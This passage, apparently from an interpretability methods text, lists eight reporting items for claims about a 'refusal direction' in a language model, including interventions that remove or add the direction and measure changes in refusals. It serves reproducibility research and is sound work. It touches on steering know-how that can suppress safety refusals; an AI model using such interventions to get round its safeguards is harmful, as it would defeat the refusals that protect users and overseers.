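Cronbach and Meehl ask the developer of a test to say what the test is supposed to measure, how well the evidence supports that reading, and what the evidence is. A claim about a direction needs the same three statements, along with a recipe exact enough for someone else to repeat. For "the refusal direction" in a given model, the recipe has eight parts:

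- Data: the texts and system prompts, the rule for labeling a reply as a refusal, the number of texts in each class, how the researcher matched the pairs, and which other features are balanced between the classes.
- Layer: where the researcher read the activations, and where the intervention took place if that was different.
- Token: the exact position, such as the end of the request or the first word of the reply, or the range of tokens in an average.
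- Estimator: the formula or training objective. For a probe, this includes the starting point and stopping rule if training ended before the direction settled.
- Centering: which average the researcher subtracted, if any. For PCA, this includes whether the differences had mixed signs and how the researcher chose the final sign.
- Penalty: its value relative to the variance of the activations, whether it changes with the number of texts, and whether the researcher chose it by detection or by steering.
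- Scale: any standardization before fitting, and the length of the final vector.
- Intervention: whether the researcher added, swapped, removed or rotated toward the direction, at which tokens and how strongly, with the change in refusals and the side effects on unrelated text.

Publishing the vector would let others test it without repeating the procedure that produced it. Publishing the covariance as well would let them convert a discriminant into a difference of means, and check how much of the difference from their own direction comes from using different texts.
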